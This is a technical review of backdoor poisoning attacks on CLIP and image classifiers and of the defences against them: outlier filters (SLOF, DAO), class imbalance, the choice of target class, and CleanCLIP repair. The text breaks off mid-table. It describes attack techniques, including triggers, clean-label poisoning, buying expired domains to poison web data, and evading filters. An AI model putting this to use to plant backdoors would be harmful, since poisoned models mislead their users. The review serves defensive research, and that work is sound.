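To use the filter, a defender first trains a CLIP model on the suspect data in the usual way. This training groups the poisoned images in a separate region. The defender then draws a random batch of pairs and measures how far each image lies from its neighbours in that batch.

The method works because poisoned pairs are rare. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, if one pair in a batch of 1,024 is poisoned, the chance that the other 1,023 are all clean is 0.9999^1023, or about 90%. In that case, the poisoned image's nearest neighbours are clean images that are far from it.

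The simplest score is the k-distance, the distance from an image to its k-th nearest neighbour. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) compares this distance with the neighbours' own k-distances:

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \text{NN}_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

Here q is the image under test and NN_k(q) is the set of its k nearest neighbours. A score near 1 means that q's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours', and a high score means that q is unusually isolated.

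Suppose five clean images sit at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, a poisoned one sits at 10, and k is 2. The poisoned image's two nearest neighbours are at 4 and 3, so its 2-distance is 7. Those neighbours have 2-distances of 2 and 1. The poisoned image scores (7/2 + 7/1)/2 = 5.25, while the clean images score between 0.75 and 2. A refinement called DAO raises each ratio to a power that depends on the number of dimensions in which the data vary near that neighbour. With a power of 2, the poisoned image's score would be about 30.6.

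If two more poisoned images are added at 10.5 and 11, the middle one has close neighbours on both sides, and its SLOF score is 0.5, lower than that of any clean image. Huang and colleagues saw this kind of failure at a poisoning rate of 10%, where SLOF's AUROC fell to 0.63 with k set to 16. Raising k to 256 brought it back to 0.9999.

The isolation argument doesn't explain everything. At a rate of 5%, a detection batch of 2,048 pairs holds about 100 poisoned images, far more than 16, and SLOF still scored 0.9987. Huang and colleagues describe the poisoned region as sparser than the rest. That would explain a large k-distance, but it less obviously explains a high ratio between neighbours in the same region.

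### Detection scores by trigger and encoder

For each attack, Huang and colleagues trained one CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder and one with a ViT-B/16, which is a transformer. The poisoning rate was 0.01% for the patch attack on the ResNet-50 model, 0.07% for the clean-label attack and 0.1% for the others in the table. The ASRs are for the undefended models, and the AUROCs are for SLOF.

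| Trigger | ASR, ResNet-50 | AUROC, ResNet-50 | ASR, ViT-B/16 | AUROC, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 0.9986 | 99.8% | 0.9642 |
| Patch, clean-label | 95.0% | 0.9710 | 19.0% | 0.7148 |
| Colour filter (Nashville) | 78.7% | 0.9961 | 41.4% | 0.9771 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 83.8% | 0.9985 | 12.2% | 0.9659 |
| Faint second image (Blend) | 75.9% | 0.9988 | 95.8% | 0.8843 |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | 67.3% | 0.9969 | 82.9% | 0.9733 |
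| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7% | 0.9874 | 36.2% | 0.8616 |

On the ResNet-50, the filter works well against every attack, and the clean-label attack is the hardest to detect. On the ViT-B/16, the clean-label score drops to 0.71. This may be partly because the attack barely worked there, so the model had learned little about the trigger, although WaNet worked even less often and SLOF still detected it at 0.97. The unaltered captions probably matter too, because a banana picture with a patch and a true caption about bananas has other banana pictures as neighbours.

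The choice of formula also matters more on the ViT-B/16. Against Blend, SLOF scored 0.88 while the plain k-distance scored 0.997. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which formula will work better. Huang and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by filtering the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any other model on what remains.

When the ResNet-50 tests were repeated on CC12M, a larger web collection of about 12 million pairs, SLOF scored at least 0.993 on every attack except the clean-label one, where its score fell from 0.971 on CC3M to 0.897. On RedCaps, another web collection, the clean-label score was 0.893, and even the plain patch score fell to 0.937. The overall finding therefore holds on other datasets, but the CC3M figures somewhat overstate how well SLOF performs against the clean-label attack.

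### The birthday cake in CC3M

Huang and colleagues ranked CC3M's images by DAO score and inspected the top-ranked ones by eye to see what the filter picks out of ordinary data. Some were placeholders that read "this image is no longer available". Websites show this notice in place of pictures they have removed, but the dataset keeps the original captions, so the same notice is paired with captions on many different subjects.

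Others were 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". They made up about 0.03% of the pool and were more than three times as many as the pairs an attacker would alter at a poisoning rate of 0.01%.

The placeholders and the cakes are both noise, but they should affect a model differently. A placeholder comes with many different captions, so the model has no single text to associate with it, whereas the cake always comes with the same caption, as a planted trigger would.

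Huang and colleagues tested whether models had learned the cake as a trigger. They started from one of the cake pictures and adjusted a pattern, and the mask that controls where it shows, until adding it to other images moved them towards the cake caption. On their own CC3M model, the pattern had an ASR of 92.38% on ImageNet photographs. On OpenCLIP's public CC12M model, the ASR was 98.92%.

A high ASR for an optimised pattern is weak evidence by itself, because such a search can also succeed on models with no such duplicates. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 ordinary image and text models and found 315 patterns that work like triggers. One pattern covering 0.9% of the image made an ImageNet classifier give the same wrong label to 93.82% of the validation images.

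As a control, Huang and colleagues repeated their search with "a photo of great white shark" as the target caption, and the two patterns they found had ASRs of only 45.37% and 13.09%. The gap supports their interpretation, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the shark searches started from random noise and the cake search started from a picture of the cake. A more decisive test would be to delete the 798 pairs, retrain the model and search again.

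It is also debatable whether the result should be called a backdoor. The cake pictures show cakes, so the caption is true. If someone pastes a cake onto a photograph of a dog, "birthday cake" is still partly correct. It becomes a backdoor in the usual sense if a small or distorted piece of the cake overrides everything else in the picture, as the recovered patterns seem to do.

If the cake is a trigger, the benchmark's labels are misleading. The 798 pairs count as clean, so a filter that removes them gets 798 false positives, and one that keeps them isn't penalised. The "never-poisoned" comparison model also contains a backdoor, which a test with banana as the target won't reveal. A defender who repairs a model with supposedly clean CC3M pairs may even be reintroducing the cake backdoor.

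### How much of the discarded data is poison?

As a defence, Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained a new model on the rest. The ASR fell below 1% for every attack except the Nashville filter (9.6%) and the attack with several targets (15%).

The copy of CC3M used in the test had 2.3 million pairs, so a poisoning rate of 0.01% means 230 poisoned pairs, and a filter that removes 10% of the data discards 230,000 pairs. Even if the filter catches all the poison, 99.9% of the pairs it discards are ones the tester never altered.

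A stricter threshold wastes less. Let π be the poisoning rate, r the share of poisoned pairs that the filter flags, and f the share of clean pairs that it flags. Then

$$\text{share of flagged pairs that are poisoned}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

Huang and colleagues report f at the threshold where r is 95%. For SLOF on the ResNet-50, their figures imply the following:

| Attack | Poisoned pairs | Share of clean pairs flagged | Clean pairs flagged | Poison among flagged pairs |
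|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 230 | 0.25% | about 5,750 | 3.7% |
| Patch, clean-label | 1,610 | 11.23% | about 258,000 | 0.6% |
| Blend | 2,300 | 0.03% | about 690 | 76% |

SLOF's AUROC is almost the same for the patch and for Blend (0.9986 and 0.9988), yet a flagged pair is about twenty times as likely to be poisoned under Blend. Most of the difference comes from Blend's tenfold higher poisoning rate and from a gap in f that barely affects AUROC. If all 798 cake pairs were among the 5,750 clean pairs flagged under the patch attack, and the tester counted them as poison, the share of flagged pairs counted as poisoned would rise from 3.7% to 17%.

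Discarding a tenth of the data barely changed average clean accuracy on ImageNet, which went from about 16.6% to 16.4% across nine attacks. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the amount of junk in CC3M, such as the placeholders, which a model is better off without. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a comparison with random deletion.

The same filter could reduce clean accuracy more on curated data. Such data contains little junk, so many of the most isolated images are likely to be rare but correct examples, such as an unusual breed of dog. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) used a different filter to remove 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a dataset with carefully checked labels. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.1 points, from about 87%.

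For a model with 17% accuracy, the same relative loss would be only 0.3 to 0.6 points, so the small drop on CC3M may partly reflect a weak model. Filtering may also do harm that this drop doesn't show. When Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on their models' embeddings, filtering mostly had little effect on accuracy. But in the run with three triggers and one target, it lowered accuracy by 6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 7 on Food101, a set of food photographs.

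### Expired links

Huang and colleagues had 2.3 million pairs instead of 3 million because CC3M is a list of web addresses with captions, and each research group has to download the images itself. Nearly a quarter of the links had stopped working by the time they downloaded theirs.

Two papers that both name CC3M may therefore have trained on different data. Huang and colleagues say that the missing pairs lowered their clean accuracy but did not affect attack or detection results. Their undefended model with the patch backdoor reached 17.0% on ImageNet, compared with 19.06% for the similar model in *CleanCLIP*. Missing data could explain that gap, though the two training runs also differed in other ways. It is harder to be sure that detection is unaffected, because SLOF scores depend on which neighbours remain. The missing images are unlikely to be a random sample, since all of a website's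 images disappear when it closes.

Dead links are also a security problem. As the placeholders show, whoever controls a web address can replace the picture while the caption stays the same. Huang and colleagues cite research by Nicholas Carlini and others, who estimated that an attacker could buy enough expired domains to poison 0.01% of a web-scale dataset for about $10, or 0.1% for about $10,000.

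### Adding noise on purpose

Another way to study noise is to add a known amount of it. *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for images, text and audio, and tests defences with and without wrong labels. Each model in these experiments handles only one kind of data (CIFAR-10 images, film reviews or spoken commands), although the paper calls the benchmark multimodal. The results therefore don't directly show how noise affects defences in models that match images with text.

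Yu and colleagues changed 25% of the labels at random and then poisoned 10% of the examples. In a separate condition, they added random noise to the data instead of changing the labels before poisoning it. The attacks worked as well as before. On images, BadNets had an attack success rate of 94.9% with or without the wrong labels. Across two detection methods and twelve attacks, average detection accuracy rose from 62.8% to 68.2% with label noise, a statistically significant increase. With noisy data it rose to 65.5%, which was not a significant increase. Yu and colleagues conclude that noise, and label noise in particular, helps defences.

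Their detailed results don't support that conclusion well. With 10% of the data poisoned, a detector that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate, so an average of 68% is poor. A detector can also become more accurate just by flagging less.

This seems to have happened with Activation Clustering, which looks for suspicious groups in a model's internal activity. Across four image results, label noise raised its average accuracy from 54% to 66%, but the share of poisoned images it caught fell from about 45% to 30%. With and without the noise, it flagged clean images about as often as poisoned ones, so it did little better than guessing. These four results and one audio result, which rose from 40% to 95%, account for about four fifths of the overall rise.

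The results for STRIP are better evidence of a benefit from label noise. STRIP flags inputs whose predicted label is unusually stable when the tester mixes in other data. Against BadNets on images, it caught 84% of the poisoned images with label noise and 55% without. Its overall accuracy fell slightly with the noise because it also flagged more clean images.

Results for repair methods were mixed. Further training on clean data reduced WaNet's ASR to 9.0% under normal conditions and 6.5% with wrong labels, but only to 62.6% with noisy images.

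Random label changes also differ from the noise in CC3M. Assigning wrong labels at random doesn't tie any visual pattern to a particular label, whereas the cake is tied to one. To test how defences handle this, researchers would have to add repeated images with repeated captions to a benchmark.

### Can any method tell a backdoor from a feature?

Nothing in CC3M shows that the cake is an accidental trigger, and an attacker could have uploaded the same 798 pictures. Khaddaj and colleagues argue more generally that no method can tell a backdoor from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack.

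Many filters are designed on the assumption that poisoned examples are a few outliers among data that follow a known pattern, but nobody has described that pattern for natural images. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cats without changing their labels. Models trained on these images became more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared. But the same images could occur in an untampered dataset collected where people often put hats on their cats. A detector that uses only the dataset must return the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

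An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary ImageNet model label the picture "tennis ball".

Khaddaj and colleagues go on to list the assumptions behind existing defences and how each can fail:

| Assumption | How defences use it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples lie apart from clean ones inside the model | They remove outliers | The attacker designs poison that blends in |
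| The trigger is small or has a simple form | They search for such patterns | The trigger is a natural object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not help the model on clean data | They remove examples that don't help with the rest | The labels are correct, as in clean-label attacks |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | They combine models so that a few examples cannot change the result | Rare features matter, so accuracy drops or the guarantee covers little poison |

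Huang and colleagues' filter depends on the assumption in the top row. They tested it against an attacker who controls training and adds a loss term to lower the outlier scores of poisoned images. SLOF still detected the patch perfectly. This is reassuring, but it was one attempt with one trigger, and the weaker clean-label results show that poisoned images can be hard to distinguish from clean ones even without the added loss term.

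Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define the strength of a feature φ as

$$s_\varphi(k)=g_\varphi(k+1)-g_\varphi(k)$$

where g_φ(k) is the model's average output on examples with the feature when k training examples contain it. Strength is therefore the effect of one more example. The reasoning is that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to prefer removing the weaker one. Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether anyone planted the cake.

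The assumption held in seven of eight experiments. In the other, 5% of the images carried the trigger, and the model had already learned it so thoroughly that one more example made no difference. Using smaller random subsets of the data solved that problem. All eight experiments used CIFAR-10, and each required training 100,000 small models, so the method is far from practical for CLIP.

### Replies to the argument

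Later theory supports the claim but narrows it. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that no single detector can work against every possible combination of clean data and backdoor unless the number of possible inputs is very small. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, their bound implies that such a detector would need a training set whose size is a number with more than 3,600 digits. But this is a worst case over all imaginable kinds of data. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific situations, and their proof allows it when clean and poisoned data never overlap.

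In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) show that an assumption about the attacker can be enough to make defence possible. In their game, the attacker has a function f and must plant a backdoor for a trigger drawn at random. The altered function may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs, including the trigger. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which pair it received.

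A defender with unlimited computing power can succeed almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of functions is. The defender relearns the function from each of several small random samples, which probably miss the backdoor, and takes the majority answer for the given input. If the model's answer differs, the input is probably the trigger.

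This result concerns checking inputs while a model is in use, not filtering training data. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the defence is impossible with realistic computing power for some very general classes of functions. The result also depends on the trigger being chosen at random. An arbitrary patch in a benchmark is arguably close to a random choice, but hats and birthday cakes are not, because their effect depends on what the data already contain.

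A more practical approach is to use trusted examples. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed such a check for image classifiers. When a scanner finds a pattern that makes the model misclassify one class as another, the check compares the pattern's features with those that normally separate the two classes, which it learns from a small set of clean images. If they largely match, the pattern counts as natural. For example, a small patch showing the eyes and beak of a junco, a kind of bird, made an ordinary model label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos.

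The check removed 78% to 100% of one scanner's false alarms, but it also made the scanner miss up to 30% more backdoors. False alarms are a serious problem for such scanners. In one competition round, up to 40% of 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. Pichler and colleagues note that most detection papers don't report false alarms on clean models.

Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) provide evidence in *Natural Backdoor Datasets* that everyday objects make triggers that are hard to defend against. They looked for objects that often appear alongside others in ImageNet and in Open Images, a large collection with several labels per picture. Jeans, for example, appear with guitars, motorcycles and skateboards. They relabelled the pictures containing the trigger object as the target class, so that 20% of the training data was poisoned.

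On Open Images, the backdoored models gave the target label to 68% of test pictures containing the trigger object. Their accuracy on clean pictures was 72%, compared with 79% for models without a backdoor. Four defences did poorly. Spectral Signatures, the best of the three that look for poisoned examples, found 65% of them. Removing the examples it flagged and retraining lowered the attack's success by only 4% on average.

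The experiment shows that defences tuned to artificial patches can fail when the trigger is an ordinary part of the scene. It doesn't show that unaltered datasets contain working backdoors. "Natural" in the title describes the trigger objects, but relabelling created the link between jeans and the target.

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. CLIP's training data pair images with captions, which describe them in more detail than class labels do, so a defender can use a model trained on other data to check whether each caption fits its image, as CASCADE does. A photograph of a dog in jeans with a banana caption would fail this check, even though the jeans look natural. A clean-label attack would probably pass, as would the birthday cake, because their captions are true.

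## How do uneven classes and the choice of target change the measured result?

CIFAR-10 has exactly 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. Data from outside benchmarks is seldom so even. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, give the example of medical datasets in which healthy samples outnumber cancer cases by more than 1,000 to 1. The usual measure of unevenness is the imbalance ratio,

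$$\rho=\frac{\max_i n_i}{\min_i n_i}$$

where n_i is the number of training images in class i. CIFAR-10 has a ratio of 1. A dataset whose largest class has 1,500 images and whose smallest has 150 has a ratio of 10.

In an uneven dataset, the target class may be large or small. A real attacker would choose a target to suit the attack, but in a test the researcher chooses it, often just once.

### Why a large class is an easier target

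A classifier weighs what it sees in an image against how common each class was in training. For a model that did this perfectly, the odds between two classes a and b would be

$$\frac{P(a\mid x)}{P(b\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid a)}{P(x\mid b)}\times\frac{n_a}{n_b}$$

Suppose a handwritten 7 has features that are 1,000 times as likely among sevens as among zeros. If the classes are the same size, a trigger must supply evidence of more than 1,000 to 1 for "zero" to change the predicted label. If zeros outnumber sevens by 200 to 1 in training, the class sizes supply a factor of 200, so the trigger needs to supply evidence of just over 5 to 1. Real networks only approximate this calculation, and a network trained on only 30 sevens also learns less about what a seven looks like.

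Lin and colleagues tested the effect of class imbalance on MNIST. They kept all the images of zeros and cut the other nine classes to an equal, smaller size. They put a patch on 18 images from the small classes and relabelled them as zeros. The attack success rate (ASR) rose as the imbalance ratio went from 1 to 200, and passed 95% at the highest ratio.

Cutting images from nine classes also shrinks the dataset. At a ratio of 200, about 6,270 of the original 60,000 images remain, so the same 18 poisoned images go from 0.03% of the data to about 0.3%. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the poisoning rate fixed at 0.3%, or about 180 poisoned images in the balanced set, and found that the uneven set was still easier to attack.

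They also tried nine attacks with weakened triggers, again at a fixed 0.3%. Every attack's ASR was 6 to 23 percentage points higher at a ratio of 200 than at a ratio of 1. It rose from 13.8% to 21.8% for the patch and from 35.8% to 55.1% for the warping attack WaNet.

Some of that rise may be unrelated to the backdoor, because a biased model wrongly assigns more inputs to the large class even without one. An unpoisoned model trained on the same uneven data would show how much of the rise these errors explain.

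On CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 200, Lin and colleagues adjusted the training to offset the advantage of the large class, and ASR fell from 99.7% to 94.3%. Class size had helped the attack, but a strong trigger worked nearly as well without that advantage.

### Detection on uneven data

Lin and colleagues also use the name RPP for their proposed detector, which adds random noise to an image three times and measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move. A triggered image tends to keep its prediction, so very little movement is suspicious. The cut-off is set using 100 clean images and depends heavily on class balance. It was about 0.5 on balanced data and about 0.001 at an imbalance ratio of 200. A biased model also gives stable predictions for many clean images, so any detector that treats stability as a sign of poisoning can flag them by mistake.

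The table shows the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that RPP and four of its twelve rivals caught when the trigger was a patch. The share of clean images wrongly flagged is in brackets.

| Detector | Ratio 1 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 93.1% (5.6%) | 35.2% (7.3%) | 0.1% (0.0%) |
| Activation Clustering | 97.8% (2.8%) | 50.8% (3.8%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |
| SCALE-UP (tests whether the label survives brighter pixels) | 100.0% (19.3%) | 95.9% (84.3%) | 67.3% (54.1%) |
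| IBD-PSC (tests whether the label survives changes to the model) | 99.4% (4.5%) | 91.2% (14.1%) | 51.7% (17.8%) |
| RPP | 98.5% (5.9%) | 96.7% (3.2%) | 83.3% (14.3%) |

On balanced data, two of the rival methods detect slightly more poisoned samples than RPP. At an imbalance ratio of 200, RPP is clearly ahead. A benchmark with even classes would not have shown most of the difference between these methods. Imbalance can also weaken RPP, whose detection rate against the wave-pattern attack SIG fell from 98.5% to 50.5%.

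The competing defences used their recommended settings, without tuning for uneven data, which probably hurt their results. Dataset size is also a problem. At an imbalance ratio of 200, CIFAR-10 shrinks to 5,225 images, and a poisoning rate of 0.3% would mean only 16 poisoned ones. A method that looks for a group of suspicious images would have few to find. Testing on a balanced set of 5,225 images would show how much of the drop comes from size alone.

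The same problem affects defences with a mathematical guarantee. DPA trains 50 models on 50 separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Its certified accuracy, the share of test images guaranteed to keep the right label despite a limited amount of poison, fell from 56.2% to 14.8%. But at a ratio of 200, each small class has only 25 images, so at least half of the 50 models are trained without any example of it. Those models would get the class wrong even without an attack.

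The tests above targeted the large class. When Lin and colleagues moved the target to a small class at a ratio of 200, RPP caught 90.0% of the poison. It caught 79.6% when the target was a mid-sized class. Both attacks still had an ASR above 90%. A smaller target was therefore not consistently harder for this detector to protect.

### Four traffic signs, three averages

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Wicked Oddities*, varied the target class while keeping the dataset the same. They used a clean-label attack with the SIG trigger on an image classifier, ranked the 43 classes by size, and targeted the 1st, 14th, 28th and 43rd. The number of classes and the results for the largest class match the paper's main experiment on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, so the dataset here is also GTSRB.

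The poisoning rate was 10% of the target class, not of the whole dataset, so a smaller target class had fewer poisoned images. For the largest class, 10% is 0.38% of all the training data.

| Images in target class | Poisoned images | ASR, poisoned images picked at random | ASR, unusual images picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 150 | 48.07% | 57.12% |
| 900 | 90 | 43.87% | 44.70% |
| 300 | 30 | 1.66% | 24.36% |
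| 150 | 15 | 16.30% | 27.75% |

The last column shows the paper's own method, which puts the trigger on images that look least like the rest of their class. The model then has fewer other cues to learn from, so it relies more on the trigger.

A researcher could summarise the random-selection column in at least three ways. The largest class alone gives 48.1%. The plain mean is

$$\frac{48.07+43.87+1.66+16.30}{4}=27.5\%$$

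and the mean weighted by class size is

$$\frac{1500(48.07)+900(43.87)+300(1.66)+150(16.30)}{2850}=40.2\%$$

All three are correct, but for different attackers. The plain mean applies to an attacker who is equally likely to pick any of the four classes, and the weighted mean to one who picks common classes more often. An attacker free to choose would take the largest class and get 48.1%. But Nguyen and colleagues consider a data supplier who controls a single class, and a supplier of the 300-image class would get 1.66%.

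The target also changes how useful the selection method looks. The method adds less than one point when the target is the 900-image class and nearly 23 points when it is the 300-image class.

ASR doesn't fall steadily with class size. The smallest class was easier to attack than one twice as large, even though it had half as many poisoned images. What the signs look like presumably matters, since some may be easier to confuse with the rest. Chance may matter too, because the paper gives a single figure for each class with no spread between runs. The experiment can't separate the effect of class size from that of the number of poisoned images, because the two change together, but poisoning 15 images in every class would make this possible.

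### Captions have no class list

A captioned collection such as CC3M has no classes. The nearest equivalent to class size is the number of captions that mention a concept, but even that is hard to determine. Carlini and Terzis gathered captions for a target by searching the training data for the target's name. A search for "basketball" also found a caption about a basketball hoop with no net outside a rural home.

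How often captions mention the target could affect a test, partly because it limits the poisoning rate in clean-label attacks, as class size does with image classifiers. If 100 captions in CC3M mention the target, the poisoning rate can't exceed about 0.003%.

In dirty-label attacks, the choice of target may affect the wording of the poisoned captions. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes taking these captions from the training data or building them from templates such as "a photo of a ...". A rare concept has few existing captions, so an attacker targeting it would rely more on templates. The resulting captions would be more repetitive, which might make them easier for a filter to spot.

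The target's frequency could also matter during repair. The model can learn what real bananas look like from clean pairs that mention them. A repair set with no pairs about the target lacks such examples, and it's unclear how much that weakens the repair.

"Banana" is a convenient target because it names a concrete object, has one main meaning, and is an ImageNet class. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) still uses it for every attack on CLIP models trained further on CC3M.

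It does not represent other kinds of target well, such as broad or ambiguous ones. With a broad target such as "food", many test images would already fit the attacker's caption, so the tester would have to decide which to exclude. An ambiguous target such as "crane" could mean a bird or a machine, and the tester would have to decide which meaning counts as a success.

A rare target may be impossible to score. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) uses "strawberry" as one of its targets but reports no retrieval ASR for it, because no caption in the 5,000 COCO test examples mentions strawberries. When a dataset lacks the target class, *BadCLIP++* (2026) counts a similar class as a hit. By that measure, its attack succeeded on 86.63% of triggered images from CIFAR-100 and 72.91% of those from a collection of pet photographs. These figures depend on which class replaces the target, so they aren't directly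 comparable with ordinary ASRs.

### Multimodal tests with more than one target

The clearest evidence that the target affects a CLIP defence also comes from *Perturb and Recover*. The paper introduces PAR, a repair method that pushes the model's embeddings away from their poisoned positions while keeping images and captions matched. The test used a striped patch, with 2,000 poisoned pairs among 400,000 from CC3M, and 250,000 clean pairs for the repair. These are the ASRs on ImageNet:

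| Target | Undefended | After CleanCLIP | After PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| banana | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| refrigerator | 99.2% | 37.7% | 34.4% |
| strawberry | 99.2% | 72.9% | 28.8% |

The three backdoors look identical before the repair, but afterwards CleanCLIP's results for them vary by 35 points. If "refrigerator" were the only target tested, CleanCLIP and PAR would seem about equally good, whereas PAR would seem far better if the only target were "strawberry".

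Some of this variation is noise. PAR's ASR had a standard deviation of 6.1 points over three runs with the banana target, so the differences within PAR's column are only suggestive. CleanCLIP's 35-point range is harder to attribute to chance, unless its results vary much more between runs than PAR's do.

The target also affects detectors that check inputs while the model is in use. *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (2024) introduces BDetCLIP, which compares an image with two sets of texts: detailed descriptions of each class, and class names followed by an irrelevant sentence. How well the image matches the text changes less between the two sets when the image contains a trigger. The table gives AUROC scores for a patch on ImageNet photographs. TeCo is a detector that distorts the image and measures how the label changes.

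| Detector | ant | banana | basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDetCLIP | 0.990 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| TeCo | 0.934 | 0.827 | 0.818 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.740 | 0.737 | 0.741 |
| STRIP | 0.597 | 0.772 | 0.527 |

Detection results vary with the target class. BDetCLIP ranks a clean image as more suspicious than a triggered one about once in 100 comparisons when the target is "ant", and about once in 14 when it is "banana". STRIP detects triggered images better than SCALE-UP when the target is "banana", but worse when it is "ant" or the third target. Yet without a defence, attacks on all three targets succeeded about equally often, at least 97% of the time with the usual class descriptions.

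For generative models, *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (Liang et al., 2025) compares five target words in its supplement: banana, chair, drugs, bomb and weapon. ASR ranged from 96.29% to 96.83% on COCO and from 95.57% to 96.13% on Flickr30K, another set of captioned images. This is good evidence that the attack works about equally well for these words. But the comparison includes no defence, and the CLIP results show that targets with equal ASRs before a repair can have very different ASRs afterwards.

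In none of these comparisons were targets chosen by how often they appear in the training captions. There seems to be no direct test of whether a multimodal defence works as well for rare targets as for common ones. The differences in results between banana, refrigerator and strawberry could come from frequency, the objects' appearance or something else.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a defence leaves an ASR of 5% for 950 common targets and 95% for 50 rare ones. The plain mean is 9.5%. If the rare targets account for only 0.1% of target mentions in the captions, the mean weighted by frequency is 5.1%. Both means make the defence look effective, but an attacker who knows about the weakness can pick a rare target and succeed 95% of the time.

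Clean accuracy can hide damage in the same way. In the CleanCLIP experiment on OpenAI's model, repair lowered ImageNet accuracy from 58.4% to 57%. The same drop could result from a small loss spread over all 1,000 classes, or from accuracy falling to zero in about 24 classes of average difficulty and staying the same in the rest.

With filters, the damage can be larger and less visible. In the version of CIFAR-10 with a ratio of 200, the nine small classes have 225 images in total, 4.3% of the data. A filter could delete all nine classes and still have a false-positive rate below 5%. On a test set with the same proportions, a model that gave every image the remaining label would be 95.7% accurate. Lin and colleagues avoid this by testing on balanced data, where such a model would score 10%. They also warn that false positives may fall unevenly on under-represented groups if the clean images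 used to set the threshold aren't representative.

A backdoor's side effects can be uneven too. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) describes an attack that makes a generative model replace or omit a chosen word, such as "cat". The paper also measures the effect on labels not in the backdoor's training data. The rate for "balcony" stayed at 20.0% and the rate for "bus" fell from 7.4% to 6.4%, but the rates for "mouse" and "teddy" rose substantially. A change confined to a few labels related to "cat" would barely affect an average over many labels.

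Some defences carry class imbalance into the repair. In *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025) first identify which labels a CLIP backdoor seems to affect, then choose clean images for the repair accordingly. Common labels get more images, and a rare label gets few even if the backdoor affects it badly. Their experiments use only one target, "umbrella", so they can't show whether the method protects rare targets as well.

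## Does the data given to a defence decide whether it works?

Anyone who repairs a poisoned CLIP model needs clean data. In published tests this cleaning set usually comes from the same collection as the poisoned data, but someone who has downloaded a model from the internet may not have such suitable data. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from tests of CleanCLIP, which researchers have run with many cleaning sets, models and triggers.

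### How CleanCLIP works

As it trains a poisoned model further on clean pairs, CleanCLIP makes an altered copy of each image, for example by rotating it or changing its colours, and of each caption, for example by swapping words. It then minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CleanCLIP}}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}}$$

The matching loss is the standard CLIP loss, which pulls each image towards its own caption. The copy loss is

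$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\langle I_j,\tilde I_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle I_j,\tilde I_k\rangle/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\langle T_j,\tilde T_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle T_j,\tilde T_k\rangle/\tau}}\right]$$

where the tildes mark the embeddings of the altered copies. The first fraction is the probability that the model picks an image's own altered copy out of all the altered images in the batch. The second is the same probability for captions.

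Bansal and colleagues argue that the backdoor is a link between a pattern in the images and a word in the captions, and that the copy loss weakens this link by training each encoder without reference to the other, even though the cleaning set contains no triggered images. Both losses were necessary in their tests. The backdoor stayed in place with the matching loss alone, while using only the copy loss cut the patch's attack success rate (ASR) to 0.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 19.1% to 13.1%, because nothing kept images and captions aligned.

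The original 2023 tests of CleanCLIP used 100,000 clean pairs from CC3M on models trained on a poisoned version of the same dataset. CleanCLIP cut the attack success rate to about 11% or less for a patch, a faint overlay, the warping attack WaNet and a clean-label patch, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point each time.

The loss alone offers little protection if the data still contain poison. When Bansal and colleagues used both losses to train a model from scratch on the poisoned pool, the patch still succeeded 90.7% of the time.

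### Cleaning sets from other sources

Bansal and colleagues also repaired the same models with 100,000 pairs from COCO or SBU Captions, another large set of captioned photographs. The table shows the remaining ASR.

| Attack | CC3M pairs | COCO pairs | SBU pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
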